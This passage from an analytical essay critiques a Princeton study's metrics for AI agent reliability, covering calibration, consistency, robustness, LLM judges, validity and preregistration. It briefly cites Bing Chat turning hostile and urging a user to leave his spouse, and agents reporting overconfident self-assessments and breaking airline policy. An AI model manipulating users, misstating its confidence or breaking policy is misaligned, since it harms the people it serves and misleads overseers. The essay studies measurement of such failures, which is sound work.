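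Accuracy still gained more points than any of these averages. Its shortfall from a perfect score also shrank by a larger proportion than that of every average except the one chosen to favor the newer agent. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore holds under most of these weightings. The size of the lag is much less certain, and so is the description of the improvement as "small". Whether 0.18 is small depends on what a deployer gains from an agent that scores 0.87 instead of 0.69.

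### Ceilings and ratios

Fault robustness and environment robustness together make up two-ninths of the aggregate. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest agent in the study, scores 1.00 and 0.94 on them. Even if every later agent had scored 1.00 on both, these two metrics would have raised the aggregate by less than one percentage point.

The ceilings on these two metrics flatten the trend slightly. Without the two metrics, and with the remaining weights scaled up, the gain between Claude 3 Haiku and the top agent would be 22 points instead of 18. The reduction in the shortfall would hardly change. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports the ceilings as a result, since it is good news that agents cope with server errors. Harder faults would leave room for improvement, though newer models might not do any better on them.

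The use of a ratio in the robustness formula is another choice, because a loss of accuracy can be described in other ways. An agent that falls from 90% to 80% and one that falls from 40% to 30% both lose 10 percentage points, but the second loses a larger share of its original accuracy.

| Measure | 90% to 80% | 40% to 30% | Which agent looks more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept (Princeton's ratio) | 0.89 | 0.75 | The first |
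| Points lost | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Growth in failures | 100% | 17% | The second |

A company that pays for every failed booking would probably care most about the last row, because its bill doubles with the first agent and rises by a sixth with the second. Princeton's ratio suits a company that counts completed work, though both companies could call their measure robustness.

If a disturbance lowers every agent's accuracy by the same number of points, the ratio is higher for more accurate agents. A loss of ten points gives a score of 0.50 to an agent that starts at 20% and 0.88 to one that starts at 80%. The metric would rise as models became more accurate, even if they were no better at handling the disturbance.

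The bias can also favor weaker agents, because some disturbances make a task easier. In the study's sample question about the Eiffel Tower, the agent has to work out that the city is Paris, but one of GPT-4o's rewordings names the city, which removes that step. Suppose rewording turns 15% of an agent's successes into failures and 5% of its failures into successes. An agent with 80% accuracy falls to 69% and scores 0.86. An agent with 20% accuracy rises to 21%, because it has many more failures that rewording can fix, and the cap lowers its ratio from 1.05 to 1.00. The weaker agent scores higher even though both are equally sensitive to wording.

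Low accuracy also makes the ratio noisy. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an environment robustness of 0.938. These figures match 16 successes in 78 attempts under normal conditions and the equivalent of 15 in 78 with altered formats, so losing one success lowers the ratio from a perfect 1 to 0.938. For an agent with 80% accuracy, the same loss would lower the ratio by less than 0.02.

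Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the robustness score and accuracy is only 0.31 (1 would mean that the two always rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relationship). With so few agents, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so the published scores don't show which of the two biases is stronger.

### Confidence that stays the same while accuracy rises

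The Brier score matters more than any other metric in the aggregate, and it depends on accuracy in a less obvious way. Imagine an agent that knows its average success rate and states it as its confidence on every task. If its accuracy is $a$, its score is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-a(1-a)$$

This gives 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Such an agent would gain 16 points as it became more accurate, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

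The formula is symmetrical, however. The same agent would also score 0.91 at 10% accuracy, because being sure of failure is as informative as being sure of success. Claude 3 Haiku, with an average accuracy of 16.7%, could have scored 0.86 by stating 16.7% confidence on every task, but it scored 0.43. Low accuracy alone therefore does not explain the older models' low scores, and overconfidence must have played a large part.

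When agents are overconfident, their Brier scores depend closely on their accuracy. An agent that claims 100% confidence on every task has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. One that always claims 80% scores 0.48 when it succeeds on a fifth of its tasks and 0.84 when it succeeds on four-fifths. Its stated confidence is the same in both cases, but its score is higher in the second because its accuracy matches the 80% it claims.

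If all 15 agents had answered "80" to every question about their confidence, their Brier scores would have differed from the published ones by only 0.04 on average.

The airline task scores give an estimate of each agent's average stated confidence. If an agent is overconfident at every level, this average equals its accuracy plus its average calibration gap (1 minus the calibration score). If it is sometimes underconfident, its real average is lower than that sum. In the table below, the row for the older Claude model uses the March 2026 version of Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, and the other rows use the scores given earlier.

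| Model (airline tasks) | Accuracy | Calibration | Highest average confidence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.53 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 91% |

Calibration rose from 0.33 to 0.89, while estimated confidence stayed near 90%. The Brier scores of the two Claude models provide a further check. They are 0.38 and 0.53, and agents with the same accuracy that claimed 88% or 89% confidence every time would score 0.39 and 0.53. Both models also have discrimination below 0.5, so their confidence did not indicate which tasks they had solved.

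The simplest explanation is that these models kept reporting about the same confidence, while the accuracy of the newer ones rose closer to it. Rabanser and colleagues offer some support for this in an appendix caption that describes all agents as severely overconfident on the airline tasks, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models. Their suggestion that developers have worked on calibration may still be right for those models, but a rise in the calibration score is not enough to establish it.

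The results on GAIA are more mixed. The same calculation gives an average confidence of at most 75% for Claude 3 Haiku, 52% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2's confidence seems to have been considerably lower than that of the other two, which partly explains its better calibration score. The imaginary agent also differs from the three most accurate agents in the study. If it were right about 80% of the time on both benchmarks, its calibration score would be almost perfect, while theirs are between 0.80 and 0.85.

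If this explanation is right, it undermines some of the study's encouraging results, because much of the progress in predictability was progress in accuracy. The aggregate would also probably overstate how much the other aspects of reliability improved, the opposite of what critics of the metrics would expect.

### The outcome consistency correction

In the preprint's first two versions, the formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake that recalls the emergence dispute. For each task, the formula divided the sample variance of the results by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs, and subtracted the quotient from 1. The divisor was meant to be the largest variance possible at that success rate.

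If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, with successes counted as 1 and failures as 0, its mean is 0.8 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.8. Dividing that sum by one less than the number of runs gives a sample variance of 0.8/4 = 0.2. The consistency score is calculated by dividing this variance by the success rate times the failure rate, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and subtracting the result from 1. The score is therefore 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the software raised negative scores to zero.

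For $K$ runs, every mixed result gives the same quotient, $K/(K-1)$, which is 1.25 for five runs. The metric could therefore show only whether all the runs agreed.

| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and Princeton thanks them by name on its dashboard. The authors explain there that they should have used the population variance, which divides by the number of runs. This is only half of the repair. With the population variance and the old divisor, the quotient is exactly 1 for every mixed task, and each of them still scores zero. To arrive at the current formula, the authors also had to replace the divisor with ¼, the largest variance that any success rate allows:

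$$1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{1/4}=(2\hat p-1)^2$$

The old divisor was supposed to separate consistency from capability by adjusting for the success rate. But when a run can only pass or fail, the success rate completely determines how much a task's results vary, so dividing that variation by the amount expected at the same rate leaves nothing to measure. The corrected formula works because it no longer makes this adjustment. An appendix to the revised paper still describes outcome consistency as normalised by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy level, which fits the old formula.

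At least some of the published scores changed. The old formula scored each of the 26 airline tasks either 0 or 1, so every average was a whole number divided by 26. In March 2026 Princeton listed Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0.423, which is 11/26, so the other 15 tasks had mixed results. The corrected formula would give the same runs between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on how those 15 tasks split between successes and failures.

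Princeton now reports an outcome consistency of 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku on the 26 airline tasks. This must come from the new formula, because the old one would have given a whole number divided by 26. The score matches 19 unanimous tasks and seven that split two to one, for which the old formula would have given 0.731.

The effect on the aggregate is small. With five runs, the correction adds at most 0.36 to a task's outcome consistency score, which has a ninth of the weight, so no agent's aggregate can rise by more than four points. Claude 3.5 Haiku would gain between 0.3 and 2.3 points on the airline tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku gains 0.3. The mistake couldn't have produced the overall finding of slow progress. On GAIA, old and new scores are not comparable because the test software was repaired at the same time.

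The mistake did more harm to the consistency results. Under the preprint formula, an agent that improved from three successes in five to four on every task still scored zero. An agent with the same chance of success on every task had an expected score of 0.33 if that chance was 80% and 0.59 if it was 90%. The corrected formula gives 0.49 and 0.71. The first two scores are almost exactly the chances of a perfect five-token answer in the example from the emergence dispute, because both metrics require five successes in a row (the consistency metric also accepts five failures, which are very unlikely here). Strict scoring may have made gradual progress look sudden to Wei and colleagues, and it made agents in the preprint look less consistent than they were.

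The error favoured the result that the authors expected. Nothing suggests that they intended it, and they fully described the problem when they published the correction. Even so, researchers are less likely to investigate a low score when they predicted one. *Key Findings* still has the heading "Outcome and Resource Consistency Remain Low", which repeats the preprint's conclusion about outcome consistency although the scale has changed. The authors give no threshold for "low".

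**Fewer runs give a higher score.** The corrected formula has a smaller problem of its own. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is $p$, its expected score after $K$ runs is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

The last term raises the score when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but its expected score is 0.20 after five runs and 0.33 after three, because the results of a few runs often agree by chance. The authors say they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate what would happen in others, which is defensible as long as they run every agent equally often.

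Some models may not have had the five runs per task that the paper specifies. Five runs of the 26 airline tasks would make 130 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's compliance of 0.669 fits this, since it equals 87/130. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy of 20.5% and compliance of 0.359 do not fit any whole number of attempts out of 130, but they equal 16/78 and 28/78, which would fit three runs per task. The accuracy figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on these tasks also fit three runs and not five. If these models had only three runs, the formula overstates their consistency relative to agents that had five.

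### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

The paper tried to separate reliability from accuracy in its formulas, but it doesn't claim the two will be unrelated in practice, since better models might well be better at both. The table gives each score's correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents, calculated from Princeton's current scores.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.93 |
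| Aggregate reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Consistency (all four metrics) | 0.54 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Robustness (all three metrics) | 0.31 |

The aggregate follows accuracy closely. A straight line through the 15 agents' scores predicts the aggregate from accuracy alone to within 0.03 for 13 of them. On that line, ten extra points of accuracy go with about 2.6 extra points of reliability. This is consistent with the finding that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy, because a close relationship can have a shallow slope. But a reader who already knows an agent's accuracy learns little more from the aggregate.

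The separate metrics give more information than the aggregate score. Two agents in the study have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.67, and their robustness is 0.99 and 0.93. Two others, with accuracies of 79.0% and 80.0%, have aggregate scores only 0.01 apart, but the order of actions is much more repeatable for the agent at 79.0% (0.78 against 0.63), and that agent is also better at identifying its own mistakes (0.66 against 0.54). Someone choosing between these two would learn a good deal from those metrics and almost nothing from the aggregate. This is good evidence for the study's claim that reliability is worth measuring separately.

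Outcome consistency looks fairly independent of accuracy, but its low correlation partly hides a curve. If an agent has an accuracy of $a$ on a benchmark, its outcome consistency there cannot be lower than

$$(2a-1)^2$$

An agent gets the minimum score for its accuracy when it has the same success rate on every task. This minimum is 0.64 at 10% and 90% accuracy and zero at 50%, so very weak and very strong agents are guaranteed a fairly high score, unlike agents in the middle.

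This makes the lack of progress on GAIA less striking. With 12.9% accuracy, Claude 3 Haiku could not have scored below 0.55, the lowest average of any agent in the study. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, at 33.2% and 62.8%, had minimums of only 0.11 and 0.07. The minimum falls as models improve from very poor to moderately good, then rises as they approach perfect accuracy. Future models with accuracies above 90% will almost certainly score higher on outcome consistency, even if their remaining failures are as erratic as before.

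Weak agents have another advantage on GAIA. Princeton's dashboard describes the metric as measuring whether the agent gives "the same final response every single time", but the formula uses only passes and failures. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question therefore scores a perfect 1, even though a customer would hardly call those answers consistent. An agent that gets 87% of its answers wrong can benefit from this on many questions.

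One can remove the guaranteed part by asking how far an agent's consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, has risen from its minimum towards 1:

$$\frac{C_{\text{out}}-(2a-1)^2}{1-(2a-1)^2}$$

This measure is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Agent A from the earlier example, which succeeds in four of five runs on every request, scores 0. Agent B, which always succeeds on eight requests and always fails on two, scores 1. The preprint's formula was meant to adjust for accuracy within each task. This measure can make that adjustment because it uses accuracy over the whole benchmark.

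| Adjusted outcome consistency | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench (airline) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

After the adjustment, agents still show no sign of becoming more consistent on GAIA, and they improve moderately on the airline tasks. This comparison covers only three models, and the adjustment doesn't correct for the number of runs or for varied wrong answers. But the GAIA result does not seem to depend on the bonus for weak agents.

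The trajectory metrics depend on accuracy because Princeton compares the actions of successful runs only. According to its methodology page, it excludes failed runs because they may differ for unrelated reasons. Claude 3 Haiku had 16 successful runs on the airline tasks, so at most eight tasks can have the two successes needed for a comparison, and these are probably the easiest ones. A model that solves most tasks is also scored on how repeatable its behaviour is on the hard ones. This gives older models a further advantage and makes later progress harder to see.

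The biases therefore run in both directions. The large weight of the Brier score is further evidence against deliberate cherry-picking. Claude 3 Haiku had 31 points of room for improvement in the aggregate, and 19 of them were in the Brier score, which rises with accuracy for any agent that keeps claiming high confidence. The ceilings, the consistency bonus for weak agents and the practice of comparing only successful runs all flatten the trend, but a team could adopt each of them for good reasons without noticing this effect.

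The objection is strongest against the aggregate, especially when its rise is compared with the rise in accuracy as if the two scales had the same units. It is weaker against particular results, such as the lack of progress in consistency on GAIA. Fixing the list of metrics before the experiments could not have prevented these problems, because a metric chosen early and in good faith can still measure something other than what its name suggests.

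## The view that each metric must be validated for its use

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they test for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is named after. On this view, trust in a metric should rest on evidence that it measures that concept and supports the decisions people base on it. Neither borrowing a metric from aviation nor choosing it in advance shows that it means what readers think it means. Borrowing it gives it what psychologists call face validity, which means that it looks sensible, and choosing it in advance prevents some kinds of tampering.

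Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this theory to fairness in computer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, builds on their framework and treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, so a metric can be good enough for one decision but not for another. The paper also distinguishes random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, from systematic error, which biases all of them in the same way. Running an agent more times reduces only random error, just as weighing yourself repeatedly doesn't correct a scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

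### What benchmark builders do now

Most benchmark builders collect little evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

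Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The last figure is based on a loose standard, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their results with other benchmarks of similar concepts (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

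The Princeton study came too late for this review, but it would do better than most on the reviewers' checklist. It defines its concept, measures the parts separately, reports error bars and removes faulty tasks. Its clearest gap is the safety judge, and Rabanser and colleagues list human-validated safety metrics as future work.

### Four kinds of evidence

**Content validity** is the degree to which a metric covers all the relevant parts of its concept. For the compliance metric on the airline tasks, the judge looks for four violations: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and successful attempts to get around the policy. An appendix describes an airline agent that must also never reveal another customer's personal data. None of the four violations covers this directly, so an agent that told a properly verified caller about someone else's booking could keep a perfect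 compliance score.

One of the paper's own examples of real failures shows a similar gap in the consistency metrics. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile in long conversations and tried to persuade one user to leave his spouse. Rabanser and colleagues say that consistency metrics would capture such behaviour. But their metrics compare repeated runs of the same task, so a chatbot that turned hostile at the same point in every run would still score as consistent. They do list reliability over long sessions as an open research question.

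**Convergent validity** means that different measurements of the same concept agree. If outcome consistency is a general property of an agent, agents that are consistent on one benchmark should also be consistent on another. The published scores for three models give a rough check. Claude 3 Haiku is the most consistent of the three on GAIA and the least consistent on the airline tasks. The scores adjusted for accuracy rank the three models in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

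Three models are too few to settle the matter. If the pattern held for all 15, outcome consistency could still be a valid measure of how an agent behaves on one kind of task. But a deployer would learn little from the average over both benchmarks and would have to test the agent on her own tasks.

**Discriminant validity** means that a metric does not simply track a property it is supposed to exclude. The Brier score has poor discriminant validity as a measure of self-knowledge, because it can improve with accuracy even when an agent's stated confidence never changes. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked the authors to check correlations among all twelve metrics, because averaging correlated metrics counts the same property twice.

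**Predictive validity** is how well a metric predicts something that matters outside the test. For self-reported confidence, the obvious thing to predict is which tasks will fail in deployment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration scores would have revealed the fault in Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A tribunal later made the airline pay damages. Their argument is plausible, but testing it would require asking the chatbot many policy questions, recording its confidence in each answer, and comparing its confidence when right and when wrong.

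A company could run the same test on live work. It would record the agent's confidence in every case, have staff determine the outcomes of a random sample without seeing the ratings, and calculate discrimination from the results. A value near 0.5 would mean that the ratings do not distinguish good cases from bad ones in that work, even if the agent did well on a benchmark. The company would have to keep the wording of the confidence question fixed, since the PREreview reviewer warns that phrasing can change the answer.

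The Princeton agents rate their confidence after finishing a task. By then a customer-service agent may already have paid a mistaken refund, so a low rating can prompt a correction but cannot prevent the mistake. A manager who wants to stop bad refunds needs evidence about ratings that the agent gives before it acts.

### Does an auditor need matching sequences?

Rabanser and colleagues justify the trajectory metrics partly by saying that varied action sequences make compliance harder to audit. Validating the metrics for this use requires testing whether auditors can check agents with higher scores more easily or more accurately.

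Suppose a refund policy requires an agent to verify the caller's identity before paying. One agent always does so, but sometimes looks up the flight before the customer record and sometimes after. If the task has four steps, two runs that differ this way have a sequence score of 0.5. Another agent never verifies identity and follows the same three steps every time, so it scores 1. An auditor checking for identity theft would much prefer the first agent. She needs to know whether the required steps happened in the required order, which a simple rule can check in each record.

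Matching sequences may still help an auditor who reads 20 records and has to generalise to 20,000, because when an agent follows one fixed routine, the records she doesn't read are more likely to resemble the ones she does. A researcher could test this by giving auditors one set of records from a repeatable agent and one from a variable agent, with the same number of hidden violations in each, and comparing how long the auditors take and how many violations they miss. If they did equally well on both sets, a bank would have no reason to require a high sequence score for its audits.

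### Errors that build up before the score

A metric also depends on the tasks, the simulated users and the grader that produce its data. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a simple model of how their faults combine:

$$V_{\text{total}}\le V_1\times V_2\times V_3$$

$V_1$ is how well the tasks represent the concept, $V_2$ is how closely simulated conditions match real ones, and $V_3$ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. In Caban's hypothetical example, a benchmark loses 30% at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, so it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of its validity.

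For τ-bench, Caban takes $V_1$ and $V_2$ from other researchers' work. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because it could pass any task in which the right response leaves the database unchanged. This gives a $V_1$ of 0.62. A comparison of simulated and real customers on the retail tasks found an average gap of 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English ($V_2$ = 0.88) and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English ($V_2$ = 0.80). Caban leaves $V_3$ blank because τ-bench grades by comparing the database with a fixed answer, so there is no second grader to disagree.

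A fixed rule can still give the wrong result every time. Caban gives the example of a grader that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", so it would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and calculates no total for any benchmark. This caution is right because the formula assumes that the three losses are independent, and the table of results combines a $V_1$ from airline tasks with a $V_2$ from retail tasks. The Princeton team also removed 24 faulty airline tasks, so the 38% may not apply to the team's version.

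An idle agent that made the same harmless look-up for every caller, stopped, and always reported 50% confidence would be almost perfectly consistent and robust. Its aggregate reliability on the Princeton metrics would be about 0.92, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues could accept this, since they say that a less capable system can be highly reliable and want their metrics read alongside accuracy. The score would then be a valid measure of how steadily an agent behaves, but not a valid basis for choosing one.

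Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters when most cases have the same answer. If two judges each flag a random 5% of runs as violations, they still agree on about 90% of runs. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the 47% is not an estimate for the whole field.

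### How the design of a judge changes its verdicts

When a language model is the grader, the researcher has to choose the model, the instructions and the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, systematically varied these choices, using ten models. In one experiment, the judges rated how positive or how toxic sentences were, using three levels of detail in the instructions and four scales. The researchers compared the ratings from the resulting 120 judge designs for each property with ratings from 10 to 15 people per sentence. In the other experiment, 60 designs were given the correct answers to difficult exam questions and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect.

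Most judges did well on average. Their ratings differed from people's by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and they marked 96.5% of the exam answers correctly. But changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the problems occurred with a scale from −3 to 3, probably because judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic".

The exam results show that judges with similar accuracy can behave differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with short instructions and 52.4% with long ones. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. These results are weakened by the fact that the researchers took most of the correct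 verdicts from agreement among the judges they were testing.

The Princeton safety metrics depend on such verdicts from GPT-4o and weight low, medium and high harm at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GPT-5.5's published airline scores are consistent with five violations in 78 attempts, for example one of high harm and four of medium harm. The table shows how different verdicts on the same runs would change the scores.

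| Judge's verdicts | Compliance | Harm severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high, four medium | 0.936 | 0.40 | 0.962 |
| One of the medium violations becomes high | 0.936 | 0.30 | 0.955 |
| The judge overlooks two medium violations | 0.962 | 0.33 | 0.974 |
| The judge finds five more medium violations | 0.872 | 0.45 | 0.929 |

Changing one verdict moves harm severity by 0.10 but hardly affects the safety score. In the last two rows, the two metrics move in opposite directions. When the judge overlooks medium violations, the agent looks safer overall but its average violation looks worse. The finding that newer models do almost as much harm when they break a rule therefore depends on a few verdicts and on where the judge sets the threshold for a violation.

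Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test judgements of harm, so the size of the effect on severity is unknown. It could well be larger than in their experiments, because they found that design mattered more on subjective tasks, and rating harm as "medium" is more subjective than marking an exam answer wrong. But Princeton used one judge for all agents, and a bias that affects every agent equally would mostly preserve their ranking.

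They recommend averaging the verdicts of two or three models. In their rating experiments, using three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) add in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that agreement among several judges raises confidence but does not prove that any one of them is valid, and they recommend validation against human judgement. This validation can also fail if the human raters disagree. Caban cites a preprint in which three psychiatrists rated a language model's mental-health advice and agreed less often than chance would predict. When experts disagree that much, the categories need a better definition before people or models can apply them.

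The weights also need a justification. They make four low-harm violations as bad as one high-harm violation, but few companies would accept one permanently deleted folder to avoid four misnamed ones.

### Weights and thresholds from the use

A deployer can often derive weights and thresholds from the consequences of a decision. Suppose a failed refund costs an airline $L$ dollars, a person can check a case for $c$ dollars, and the check always catches the failure. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, checking pays when the expected loss $(1-p)L$ is greater than $c$, which means

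$$p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a failure costs $60 and a check costs $6, the airline should send a case to a person whenever the agent's chance of success is below 90%.

This calculation also shows that the airline needs to measure the failure rate among cases where the agent claims at least 90% confidence. If more than 10% of those cases fail, the airline is skipping checks that would save it money. The general calibration score can look good even when this happens. An agent that claims 91% confidence on every case and succeeds in 79.5% has a calibration score of 0.885, but the airline would check none of its cases and about a fifth of them would fail. GPT-5.5's averages on the airline tasks are close to these figures, although its confidence ratings vary between cases.

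Rabanser and colleagues let deployers choose their own weights, and suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work. The PREreview reviewer wanted more guidance, such as a table recommending weights based on how reversible the agent's actions are, how closely people supervise it and how much is at stake.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a full procedure. It applies to the deployed system, including its model, tools, access rights and owner, because the same product is riskier with permission to change live records than in a read-only trial. The draft defines reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits. A bank must state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take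 and which controls contain it, and these statements determine the tests.

Their draft adopts many of the Princeton measures but does not combine them into one score. The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before the test runs. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, even if its average performance is high. Agent C from the earlier example has a better average than agent D, but a floor of 0.6 on both dimensions would exclude C, whose robustness is 0.5, and admit D.

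The proposal also includes tests of the human reviewers. A bank that says its staff approve every important action must show from its records how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposed action. Testers can insert proposed actions with deliberate mistakes, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. This checks the airline calculation's assumption that a person always notices the failure.

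Floors remove the need to decide how much consistency makes up for poor robustness, but someone still has to choose their values. A bank that has already tried an agent informally could set floors that it knows the agent will pass. Hsu and colleagues partly address this with a higher level of assurance, for which an independent assessor runs the tests. The assessor can confirm the result, but a floor of 0.6 still needs a reason based on what happens to customers when an agent scores below it.

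### The price of validation

The main practical objection is that validating each metric takes too long. Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected about 15,000 human ratings for the first part of their study, and those ratings covered only two properties of single sentences. Caban recommends that experts assess 100 sample tasks, that real users repeat at least 50 tasks that simulated users have done, and that people check a sample of the grader's verdicts. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.2. Evidence that confidence ratings predict one model's failures may not hold for its successor, and under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, changing the model can void an agent's profile.

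Some of the evidence for a metric's validity takes little work to gather. Convergent and discriminant checks need only benchmark scores, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 benchmarks. The calculations that showed the Brier score's weaknesses needed only Princeton's published figures.

Predictive evidence is harder to get, because it requires deployment data and the metrics are supposed to help decide whether to deploy. A company can partly get around this by running a trial in which the agent proposes actions and people carry them out. But if it only tries agents with high scores, the differences between them may be too small to show whether the score predicts anything. Rare disasters also take a lot of data to detect. If an agent does serious harm once in 10,000 cases, a company needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

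Rabanser and colleagues argue that researchers cannot wait for a complete theory before measuring reliability, noting that software engineers counted defects before they developed formal models. This is a good reason to publish metrics before they are fully validated, as long as the claims based on them are equally provisional. Using a metric to compare two agents in a research paper requires less evidence than using it to decide whether one of them can move customers' money.

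A more awkward objection is that requiring validation gives researchers new choices. They can decide which kind of validity to test, which outcome to predict and how strong a correlation is enough, then report only the checks that turned out well. Even careful reviewers of validity disagree. When two of Bean and colleagues' experts assessed the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Caban estimates that about 80% of the surveyed papers used unsuitable, incomplete or no measures of agreement between graders, but the four raters' figures (from Caban and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%. The raters agreed much better on whether a paper reported any such measure, so Caban bases the argument on that simpler count.

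Two practices would limit this freedom. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark builders to publish their whole checklist and explain every item they skipped, which makes missing evidence visible. Researchers could also preregister the validity test and its passing mark. For example, before looking at any live cases, a company that wants to use confidence ratings could commit to dropping them if their discrimination is below 0.7.

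## Whether fixing metrics in advance prevents confirmation bias

Rabanser and colleagues say they fixed their list of metrics before the experiments, but the only evidence is their own statement. A public commitment is a stronger safeguard. For example, a company that has publicly promised to drop confidence ratings with a discrimination below 0.7 can't quietly lower the threshold to 0.6 later. How much fixing the list protected against confirmation bias depends on which choices it settled and on how choices made after the experiments distort results.

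### Why late choices favour the expected result

Suppose a developer updates an agent and the update makes no difference to its reliability. A researcher who expects an improvement compares the two versions on twelve metrics. She tests each at the usual 5% level, so each metric has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the twelve tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

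$$1-0.95^{12}=0.46$$

If she had named one metric beforehand and reported only that one, her chance would have been 5%.

Reliability metrics are rarely independent, because they often use the same runs. A lucky batch of runs raises several scores at once, so false positives tend to occur together. The researcher still gets 0.6 false positives per study on average, but more of her studies have none than if the metrics were independent. The next table assumes normally distributed errors, one-sided tests and the same correlation between every pair of tests.

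| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive in twelve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

Twelve tests with a correlation of 0.5 carry about the same risk of at least one false positive as six independent tests. At a correlation of 0.9, the risk is the same as for two or three independent tests.

Fixing the list does not lower these figures by itself. If the researcher registers all twelve metrics and then bases her headline on whichever one improved, her chance of a false headline is still 46%. Registration does let her readers see that she promised twelve results and ask about the other eleven. To get back to 5%, she also has to specify in her plan which result will decide the question, or require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest way to set that stricter requirement is to divide the 5% threshold by twelve, though this is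 stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated.

If three independent metrics each have an even chance of showing slow progress, a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results has a seven in eight chance of finding at least one that does. This problem can arise without significance tests, which play no part in the Princeton study's main claim.

The Princeton hypothesis also differs from the usual one because it predicts little change. A crude measurement usually works against a drug company, which hopes to find an effect, but it can produce the result Rabanser and colleagues expected even if nobody is aiming for it. If reliability has really improved but a metric would detect the improvement only 30% of the time, a team that expects no improvement will seem to be right in 70% of its studies. This is true even if the team fixes the metric in advance.

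### What other sciences have found

Preregistration in its modern sense began in parapsychology, the study of claimed powers such as telepathy. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces it to Martin Johnson, who introduced it in 1974 at a new journal he edited. Medical registries are older, but they were originally meant to help experimenters recruit participants. The World Medical Association now requires researchers to register every clinical study before recruiting the first subject.

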